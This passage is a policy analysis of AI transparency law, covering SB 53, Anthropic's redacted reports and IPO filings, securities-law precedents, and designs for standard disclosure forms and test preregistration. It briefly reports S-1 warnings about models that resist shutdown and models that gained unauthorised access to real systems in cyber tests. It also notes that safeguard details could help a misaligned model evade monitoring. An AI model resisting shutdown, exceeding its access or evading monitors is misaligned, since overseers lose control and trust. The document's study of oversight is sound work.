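| Usage | The kinds of task they do; how long they run without a person steering them; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
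| Safety measures | What monitoring and controls exist; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules |

Four of the questions come first because their answers would be valuable and take little effort to give. A developer would explain which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safety measures apply to the internal models, and how much of the work on its training process a human expert reviews. It would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to a section in each system card because companies publish system cards only when they release something.

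Under the proposal, companies would report much more than in the summary that SB 53 leaves undefined. On human review, for example, almost any company could write "Humans oversee all important changes", but "An expert reviewed 60 per cent of changes" would be harder to write if it were false, and readers could compare it with the next report.

Its main weakness, as Charnock and colleagues admit, is that outsiders could not check most of the answers. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would stay on record and could later be used against the company. This risk deters lies better than it deters selective answers, and only if someone eventually learns the truth. They also concede that questions about governance might discourage companies from examining their own practices, much as a duty to publish test results can discourage testing, and that companies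 might disclose nothing beyond what the list asks for.

### How strong the case for secrecy is

Some information about internal models would help a rival. Figures on how a company divides its computing power between stages of training could save a competitor months of failed experiments. Knowing what share of training changes a person reviews seems much less useful to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish broad summaries, withhold some facts until after a release and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

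Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions goes beyond its own profits. Its chief executive called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and a company that thinks AI research is already moving too fast has a public-spirited reason not to publish methods that would speed it up. But the same redactions protect its lead, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. The headline alone may also encourage rivals to put more computing power into automating their own research, because they will know that AI has helped to double a competitor's pace. Laboratories in Ding's model face the same difficulty when a public warning reveals how far they have advanced.

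Whether disclosure helps attackers depends on what the company reveals. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing alignment practices seldom exposes a weakness, but a detailed account of safeguards might help a hacker, or a misaligned model that had learned about the monitoring system meant to catch it. Secrecy can also weaken security, because outsiders find flaws that staff miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

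These arguments are much stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure, a distinction that a British parliamentary committee has tested. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report on 27 November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not supply the unredacted version because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

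Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic could object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. If each body that holds a document has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of ten such bodies will leak it is about 18 per cent. This is a reason to limit the number of recipients, but it does not explain why a legislature should be left out. White's letter did not discuss a confidential copy, and Byrne asked for one by 11 December.

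## What securities law shows about mandated disclosure

Companies that sell shares to the American public have had to publish facts about themselves since the 1930s, so economists and courts have had decades to observe how firms respond to disclosure rules. This record is directly relevant to AI because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and, while preparing to do so, told investors something that had not been in its safety reports.

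### When a company may stay silent

The usual test for disclosure in securities law is whether a fact is material, so a company does not have to reveal everything investors would like to know. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact has to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test that covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because companies afraid of lawsuits would then bury shareholders in trivia.

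*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a manufacturer that publicly and falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. The Court applied the TSC test to fraud claims by people who had traded the company's shares. It held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent of a company's value costs shareholders 4 per cent on average, while a 90 per cent chance of losing 1 per cent costs them 0.9 per cent. Courts don't literally make this calculation, but a company cannot treat a risk as immaterial just because it is unlikely.

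A company can keep even a material fact secret if no rule requires it to disclose that fact. The Supreme Court wrote in *Basic* that silence, "absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". But if the company speaks, it must not tell a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

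A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. An international shipping rule adopted in 2016 would cap the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its filings. In February 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41 per cent. Moab, an investor, argued that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, required companies to discuss such known trends. Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main rule against securities fraud, covers untrue statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot use it to sue over a pure omission, even one that breaks SEC disclosure requirements.

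The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required information. Investors also have a stronger legal claim when a company registers shares for sale to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

### Misleading statements under SB 53

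Section 22757.12(e) of California's SB 53 uses similar language. It bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks.

Unlike Rule 10b-5(b), SB 53 does not expressly mention omissions. But its ban on false or misleading statements very probably covers half-truths, because "misleading" would add nothing to "false" if it covered only untrue statements, and because courts must construe the act liberally. The ban does not cover pure omissions, since it requires a statement, although a developer that left out a required summary would break another part of the law.

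SB 53 does not define "materially". A securities court can ask what a reasonable investor would think important, but a transparency report has no single kind of reader. A result that would change a biosecurity official's view of a model might mean little to a customer who uses the model to write invoices.

In the earlier hypothetical case, a developer ran nine biological weapons tests under its framework, and a researcher ran a tenth that gave a worrying result. Suppose the developer writes, "Our testing found no sign that the model could help someone build a biological weapon." That may be true of the nine tests, but the tenth makes it misleading. The statement "The model stayed below our threshold in all nine assessments under our framework" would be much easier to defend because it claims less.

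A short report does contain fewer statements that could be challenged as misleading, though. Suppose each factual sentence has a 1 in 200 chance of being materially misleading by mistake. A report with ten such sentences has a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one misleading sentence, and a report with 400 has an 87 per cent chance, even if the longer report is a far better guide to the model. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces this problem, but the statement must also have been reasonable, so the exception does not protect an honest but careless claim.

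This is stricter on paper than Rule 10b-5, under which investors must prove that a company intended to deceive them or, in the lower courts, was reckless, but it is much weaker in practice. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, only large developers face it, and it cannot exceed $1 million per violation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A large developer that shortens its system card on legal advice is probably less worried about this penalty than about private lawsuits in which someone might quote the card.

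### The 1995 safe harbour and the risk-factor rule

With the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress tried to make companies less afraid of speaking. The act created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts. In private lawsuits, it protects a company that labels a forecast as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. It also protects a forecast if the investor cannot prove that the company knew it was false. The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings.

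Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, compared forecasts before and after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. After the act, more firms issued earnings and sales forecasts, and they issued more of them, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Technology companies were booming at the time, which might explain some of the increase, but the firms most exposed to lawsuits increased their forecasts the most, as one would expect if legal risk had been keeping them quiet.

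The safe harbour also gave companies a reason to list their risks, since protection depended on giving the warnings. In December 2005 the SEC made such lists compulsory in most annual reports. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2016) studied the change. While the lists were voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit named more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than low-risk companies. After the rule took effect, the low-risk companies caught up. But while the high-risk companies' lists had been significantly more informative about how risky the companies were under the voluntary system, they no longer were under the compulsory one.

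Annual reports also became longer and vaguer. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. They sorted the text into 150 topics, and three of them, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all the growth. The reports contained more boilerplate and repetition and fewer specifics.

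Generic warnings take little effort to write and give a company some legal protection, because it can later tell a court that it had mentioned the danger. But warnings can also be informative. Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it and that investors took the information into account. Still, a sentence such as "our models may behave in unexpected ways" applies to every AI developer, so readers cannot use it to tell a careful company from a reckless one.

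In 2020 the SEC tried to limit padding in risk disclosures. A company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages must now add a summary, and it must put generic risks at the end under their own heading.

Courts have also made one common form of vagueness legally risky, which is describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023, the federal appeals court that covers California allowed investors to sue because such a warning can mislead people. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

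### Rules that let the company decide what matters

Since November 2020, the SEC has required companies to describe their "human capital resources". If material, they must disclose their number of employees and any measures or objectives they focus on in managing staff. The SEC chose not to define human capital or to require standard figures such as staff turnover.

*Discussing Human Capital* (2021), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reviewed S&P 500 companies' human capital disclosures. They ranged from about ten words to more than 2,000, averaging roughly 800, and about a quarter of the companies gave no figures beyond headcount. A short description might mean that a company does not track turnover, or that its turnover is embarrassing. SB 53's transparency reports have the same weakness, since a developer's own framework determines which assessments it must summarise.

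The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents is more precise but also depends on the company's judgment. A company must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The fear was that companies would avoid reporting by calling every incident immaterial.

Some of the first companies to use the new form reported incidents they had not determined to be material. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both reported that Russian state hackers had read staff email. Both used the section for material incidents, although each said the hack had not materially affected its operations. Later that year, the law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 disclosures by 48 companies and found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact. An incident can be material before anyone has measured its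 effects, so not all of the other companies were reporting more than the rule required. But many reported before deciding whether the incident was material, or after deciding it was not.

Companies probably filed unnecessary reports because reporting too much risked a day of bad headlines, while failing to report something they should have risked an SEC investigation and a lawsuit. Reporting early also let a company appear open without admitting to serious harm.

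In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who led the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to use a different section of the form for incidents they had found immaterial or had not yet assessed. He wanted to keep the voluntary reports but worried that investors would mistake them for reports of material incidents or stop paying attention to the category. California's incident office may face a similar problem, because SB 53 also encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

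In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal its four-day reporting rule, which they said could interfere with the response to a cyberattack. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, began a review of Regulation S-K, which covers risk factors and human capital, to cut disclosure that is not material. Neither the request nor the review changed the rules by itself.

### Evidence that mandates can work

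The best-known evidence in favour of compulsory disclosure comes from 1964, when Congress required the larger over-the-counter companies, whose shares traded privately between dealers, to publish regular financial reports. Companies listed on the stock exchanges had been doing so since the 1930s.

In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) measured how share prices responded when the amendments extended mandatory disclosure to large over-the-counter companies. They compared these companies with listed companies of similar size and valuation that the amendments did not affect. Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, the most affected companies outperformed the listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent. The most affected companies also gained about 3.5 per cent in the weeks around announcing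 that they had begun to comply.

Companies may not have disclosed voluntarily, despite the apparent value to shareholders, because managers made the decision and some of them benefited from secrecy. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests, and they accept that part of the gain may have come at the expense of insiders. A legal requirement also stops companies from ending disclosure when the news turns bad, which they can do if they publish voluntarily. The 1964 changes also included rules on insider trading and shareholder votes, so the study does not show that financial reports produced the whole gain.

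*The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2016) reviews several decades of research and finds little evidence on what disclosure rules cause, and even less on whether their benefits exceed their costs. The effects are hard to isolate because most rules apply to all companies at once, leaving no comparison group, and because legislators often tighten enforcement at the same time or act just after a scandal. Leuz and Wysocki also point out that the main economic argument for a mandate rests on effects outside the disclosing company, which researchers have seldom measured.

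In 1999 regulators began to require every company quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small American companies, to file reports with the SEC. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the cost drove many of the smallest companies off the market. But companies that had already been filing saw their share prices rise and their shares become easier to trade, probably because investors came to trust the market as a whole. An AI developer that already publishes a great deal might benefit in the same way from a rule that binds its rivals, which would help explain why Anthropic supported SB 53.

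Disclosure to investors can also change how safely a company operates. Since 2010, American companies that own mines have had to include their safety violations in their reports to the SEC, although the government already published the same records online. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. The requirement reduced safety citations by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, and it lowered labour productivity by about 0.9 per cent. Since the records were already public, the requirement seems to have worked by putting them where shareholders would notice them.

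### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its registration statement, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted more than 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the document. They include warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and about models that resist being shut down. Some are quite specific. For example, Anthropic stated that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, but it had already disclosed break-ins of this kind in July.

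In 15 days, Anthropic twice changed what it had written about AI speeding up its own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions with the company's other statements. The first public discussion in the table below is Anthropic's post *When AI builds itself*, which presented models building their successors as a future stage and gave the date as "20XX?"

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on AI speeding up Anthropic's research |
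|---|---|---|
| June | Public post | AI might one day build and train its own successors |
| August | Risk report | AI had sped up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | S-1 | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in the past, and might "imminently meet" its safety threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
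| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, judging by future models and its overall rate of progress |

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company meets it if it has a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. As Zinner points out, the system card of 9 November and the filing of 10 November can both be true, because the card dealt with one model and the filing with the company's overall direction.

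This difference shows a gap in SB 53. A transparency report covers a particular model at the time of its release. A developer that concludes its research as a whole is speeding up does not have to say so in any public document the law requires, unless it changes its framework. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The 2 November change also fits the case law on warnings. In October, Anthropic had warned that it "may not identify" an acceleration in time. If it had already missed one, that warning carried the same legal risk as Facebook's warning about misused data. Anthropic's lawyers may have added the admission for this reason, though the company has not explained the change. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed in the amendment that it was considering changes to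 its policy to keep people in control of developing its frontier models.

### Why investors may learn more

Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If Anthropic had left out a material fact that it was required to state, and the shares fell by 10 per cent when the fact emerged, buyers could claim up to about $8.1 billion under Section 11, roughly 8,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Buyers would have to show that they bought shares issued in the offering, and Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall, but its potential liability would still far exceed the SB 53 penalty.

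Thousands of people can bring a Section 11 claim, but only California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question the company. The registration statement must be accurate when it takes effect, so companies amend it as facts change. The 1995 safe harbour did not protect Anthropic's forecasts because the company was making an initial public offering.

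The November changes may have other explanations. On 5 November, between the two amendments, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and silence about the threshold would have looked strange after that. Anthropic may also have finished its own analysis that week. Its safety policy also played a part, since investors' lawyers could not have asked whether the company had crossed a threshold if it had not published one.

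The fact may also have helped to sell shares. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first amendment, notes that sceptics see a prospectus as part disclosure and part publicity, and that a claim to be close to self-improving AI might be a sales pitch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. The news of 10 November would alarm a reader worried about safety, but a shareholder might take it as a sign that the plan was working.

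### Where investors and the public want different things

Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster, the expected cost to society is $5 billion a year. The shareholders' expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the company's value, which might not be enough to make the risk material. Investors diversified across the whole economy would suffer more from such a disaster, but materiality legally depends on whether the fact matters to someone deciding about this company's shares.

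SB 53 and securities law also cover different losses. Under SB 53, a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a hack that cut a developer's market value by $2 billion would not count as a catastrophe for that reason alone. Investors' damages under securities law depend on the share price. A test showing that a model could help someone poison a reservoir could matter greatly to the people who drink from it but barely affect the share price, particularly if the developer could fix the problem before release.

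Shareholders also benefit when research methods stay secret. According to Zinner, the 10 November filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. An investor can act on the filing's conclusion alone, but a regulator needs the underlying forecasts to decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force the company to publish more or less.

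Mills called the S-1 an unusually candid warning. Mowshowitz thought it considerably played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as routine. Both have a point, because 90 pages of risk factors can include a frank sentence about human extinction and still leave readers thinking that the company and its risks are ordinary.

Securities law also puts the most pressure on a company when it sells new shares. Anthropic must now file regular reports, and the SEC can punish it for leaving out required information. But after *Macquarie*, shareholders cannot use Rule 10b-5(b) to sue over a pure omission in those reports. If the company concludes next year that its research has sped up again, it will face much less legal risk for saying nothing than it did in November.

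## Rules that make silence visible and costly

A company can often drop a subject from its regular reports to investors without anyone noticing, because readers did not expect to find it in a particular place. Some disclosure rules are designed to make such gaps stand out. They change what readers, or the law, will conclude when a fact is missing, rather than trying to list every fact a developer must reveal.

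### Fields that a developer must answer

The simplest design is a standard form in which the developer must answer every question but may answer "not assessed". For each listed danger, the developer says whether it ran a test and, if it did, gives the result or marks it as withheld.

In Dye's model, if half of developers have no result, about 21 per cent of all developers hide a bad one, and readers estimate a silent developer's result at 0.41 on the uniform scale. With the form, a developer has to lie to hide a result, by ticking "not assessed". Suppose one in ten would do so. The rest publish, because readers would assume the worst about a result marked as withheld. The share of developers hiding a result then falls to about 2 per cent.

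As a side effect, the form makes skipping the test more attractive. "Not assessed" is now nearly always true, so readers' estimate of a developer that ticks it rises from 0.41 to 0.49. A form like this therefore needs a companion rule that requires the important tests or penalises ignorance.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have already drawn up a list of suitable questions for chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM is voluntary and covers, for example, how many questions a test contained, whether the model's safeguards were on, how human experts scored, and what result would have ruled the danger out.

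*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Of the 23 criteria, there were 16 that at least one report met in full or in part, but no single report came close to meeting 16 on any one test. Google gave margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Since each company left out something that a rival had published, some of the gaps were probably oversights, which a form would easily fix.

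Google's omission of expert scores still mattered. Its report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

The table below shows how a developer might fill in a form for one biological test. The test and figures are invented. Most of the questions follow STREAM, and the last covers tests the developer ran but did not report.

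| Question | Minimal answer | Evasive answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the test measure? | Fixing faults in virology experiments | Relevant biological knowledge | Whether the model can fix faults in virology experiments, a skill that novices usually lack |
| How many questions, and of what kind? | 200, multiple choice | An extensive set designed by experts | 200, multiple choice, with one sample question attached |
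| Were safeguards on? | On | Configured to reflect real-world use | Off, then repeated with them on |
| Score | 3% | Within acceptable limits | 46% with safeguards off (margin of error 39–53%); 3% with them on |
| Human comparison | Not assessed | In line with expectations | Twelve virologists averaged 38% |
| What score would have ruled out the danger? | None set | We take a holistic view | Set in advance: the whole margin of error below the experts' average. The model did not meet this |
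| Biological tests run but not reported | One | Exploratory work informs our approach | One, withheld as hazardous; a government institute has read it and confirms the reason |

The minimal answer is useful even at about fifteen words. From it, a reader learns that the developer reported no score with safeguards off, did not compare the model with anyone, set no threshold and left out a test. The evasive answer is longer and contains almost no information, but a hurried reader might think it more thorough. A regulator can prevent most evasive answers by requiring a number, a date or a choice from a list before any free text.

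A disclosure rule that only lists topics allows vague answers. California's AB 2013 requires a training-data summary addressing "twelve enumerated topics" (court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but it lets developers answer in their own words, and the first disclosures were vague.

Standard questions can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as the older o1. It had used a version in which each question has one right answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, later used a harder version that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. If a statute had prescribed the easier version, the disclosed results would have shown no progress. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends ways of updating the thresholds in AI rules and, if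 necessary, replacing the measures behind them. The same reasoning applies to the questions on a form, so a legislature would do better to let an agency revise them than to write them into the statute.

Some disclosures would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Without the statement, developers could use "withheld as hazardous" as an excuse to omit anything embarrassing.

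### Comply or explain

Unlike a form, which records what a developer did, a comply-or-explain rule sets a standard, such as testing each model with its safeguards off, and lets a developer depart from it if the developer says so and gives reasons. This flexibility is attractive because a developer with an unusual model can skip a pointless test, and readers still learn that it did.

Corporate governance codes have worked like this since Britain adopted the approach in the early 1990s, and companies' explanations are often poor. A 2009 study of listed companies across the EU, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics for the European Commission, found that companies did not adequately explain more than 60 per cent of their departures from code recommendations. Some only stated the departure, and others gave a general or limited reason. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 British companies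 from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose over time, but that companies departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations.

Both findings suggest that companies take the duty to declare a departure more seriously than the duty to justify it. A declaration alone is still useful for AI, because readers often don't know that a departure has occurred. But any developer could write an explanation such as "our internal processes are robust", and would lose little by doing so unless someone rejects it.

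The flexibility does have value when companies use it honestly. In another study of British companies, Arcot and Bruno found that those with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than all others, including those that complied in full. A regulator that treated every departure as a failing would push such companies into pointless compliance.

In 2014 the European Commission recommended that companies departing from a corporate governance code explain how they had departed from it, why, who made the decision, when they expected to comply and what they were doing instead. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that skipped outside biological testing would have to write something like "No qualified tester was available before release; one will start on 3 March, and until then we block all virology questions." Readers could then check whether the tester started on that date.

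### Registering tests in advance

Requiring a form or an explanation does not prevent a developer from running a test many times and reporting the most convenient result. Suppose each way of setting up a test has a 20 per cent chance of making a dangerous model look safe. A developer that tries ten independent set-ups has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one reassuring result. If it must name a single set-up beforehand, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

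Under a registration rule, the developer files a dated plan before the test, stating the method, the threshold and what it will do if the model crosses the threshold. After the test, it reports the result, any changes to the plan, and any other tests it ran but left out. The developer can delay revealing the plan by first publishing a hash, a short code computed from the document that does not reveal its contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

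In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) turned 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation into a checklist, and they are now consulting experts on it. The checklist includes a public plan before the test is built and another before it is run. It also covers whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and how the developer handles the "file-drawer" risk that evaluations go unreported.

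Their working tool, which displays published results for 635 benchmarks, is less ambitious. It has a space for a link to a registered plan, but none of the benchmarks has one. Reuel and colleagues deliberately omitted most steps that leave no published trace, because extra paperwork had put people off earlier reporting schemes. A law would not have to make this compromise, because compliance would not be voluntary.

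The best evidence on registration comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Of those published before 2000, when advance registration became standard for such trials, 57 per cent reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 8 per cent of later ones. Treatments and trial methods also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but a drop that large is hard to explain without it.

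Registration does not guarantee a report, but it makes it possible to count the missing ones. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked trials that had to post results on the American public register within a year of finishing, and found that only 41 per cent had done so on time.

AI tests are easier to manipulate than drug trials because they are quick. A developer can try a test informally in an afternoon, see that the result is acceptable and then register it. Unless it has to number its plans, it can also file several and later reveal only the one that worked. A list of unreported tests should include the topic of each test as well as the total number, because players in the coloured-urn experiment were not sceptical enough when they knew only the number.

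### Presuming the worst

Contract law offers another way to penalise silence. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) asked what courts should do when a contract doesn't mention something. The usual answer was to assume whatever most people would have agreed to. They argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed side would dislike, to give it a reason to speak up. They called this a penalty default.

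Their best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft for copying, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits that the carrier could not have foreseen. Under that rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has to say so in advance or bear the loss. Eric Posner (2006) argued that contract law has no true penalty defaults, so the old cases are better used to illustrate the device than as evidence that it works.

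Applied to AI, the law would presume that a model has a listed dangerous capability until the developer shows otherwise. A developer that filed nothing about biological weapons would have to use stronger filters and tighter security, as though its model could help build such weapons.

The developer then has reason to test only if the expected saving from a good result exceeds the cost of testing. Suppose the protections cost $8 million and a convincing test costs $1 million. If the developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model lacks the capability, the expected saving before the cost of the test is $2.4 million, so it tests. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected saving is $0.8 million, and the developer is better off accepting the presumption. The public then gets the protections but doesn't learn whether the model has the capability. This is still much better than what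 usually happens under a plain duty to disclose, where the developers with the worst suspicions about their models avoid testing and don't have to add any protections.

Anthropic has applied a similar presumption to itself. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 its stricter ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out.

California's Proposition 65 also creates something close to a legal presumption. A business must warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. A warning sign costs far less than a toxicology study, so businesses put up signs in coffee shops and car parks, and most people stopped reading them. A presumption draws out information only if accepting it has serious consequences for the business. If AI developers could satisfy the rule by printing "this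 model may have dangerous capabilities", they would print it in every system card.

A developer could also try to escape the presumption with a weak test, so the law has to specify what counts as proof. STREAM's questions about how testers drew out the model's abilities would help. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined described this in full. The burden would fall hardest on small developers and on those that release their models' weights publicly, who cannot add filters after release. The presumption also cannot cover dangers that no one has thought to list.

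### What American courts allow

In the United States, a company can challenge a disclosure rule under the First Amendment, which protects a speaker from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
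- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws pass it.

The most important recent ruling is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a climate disclosure case. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided it on 9 November 2026. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that business groups had sued over two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2023.

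The Ninth Circuit panel let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated these figures as commercial speech because they are factual and bear on investment, and found that the rule probably passes intermediate scrutiny. A duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions probably fails strict scrutiny.

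So does the second law, which required reports on climate-related financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and give value-laden opinions on a contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale expected further appeals.

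By this reasoning, most of the sample form looks fairly safe because it covers facts about the developer's own operations, such as whether it ran a test, how the model scored and whether the safeguards were on. A question such as "How likely is this model to contribute to a catastrophe?" looks much more like the climate-risk report. Sokhansanj and Arnold had already advised legislators in June to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie the questions to a product, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The "explain" half of comply or explain is more exposed than the "comply" half because it requires companies to give reasons.

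The only AI case so far to test these points is xAI's challenge to AB 2013. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He reasoned that the disclosures it requires were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announces a brief supporting California. The brief argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

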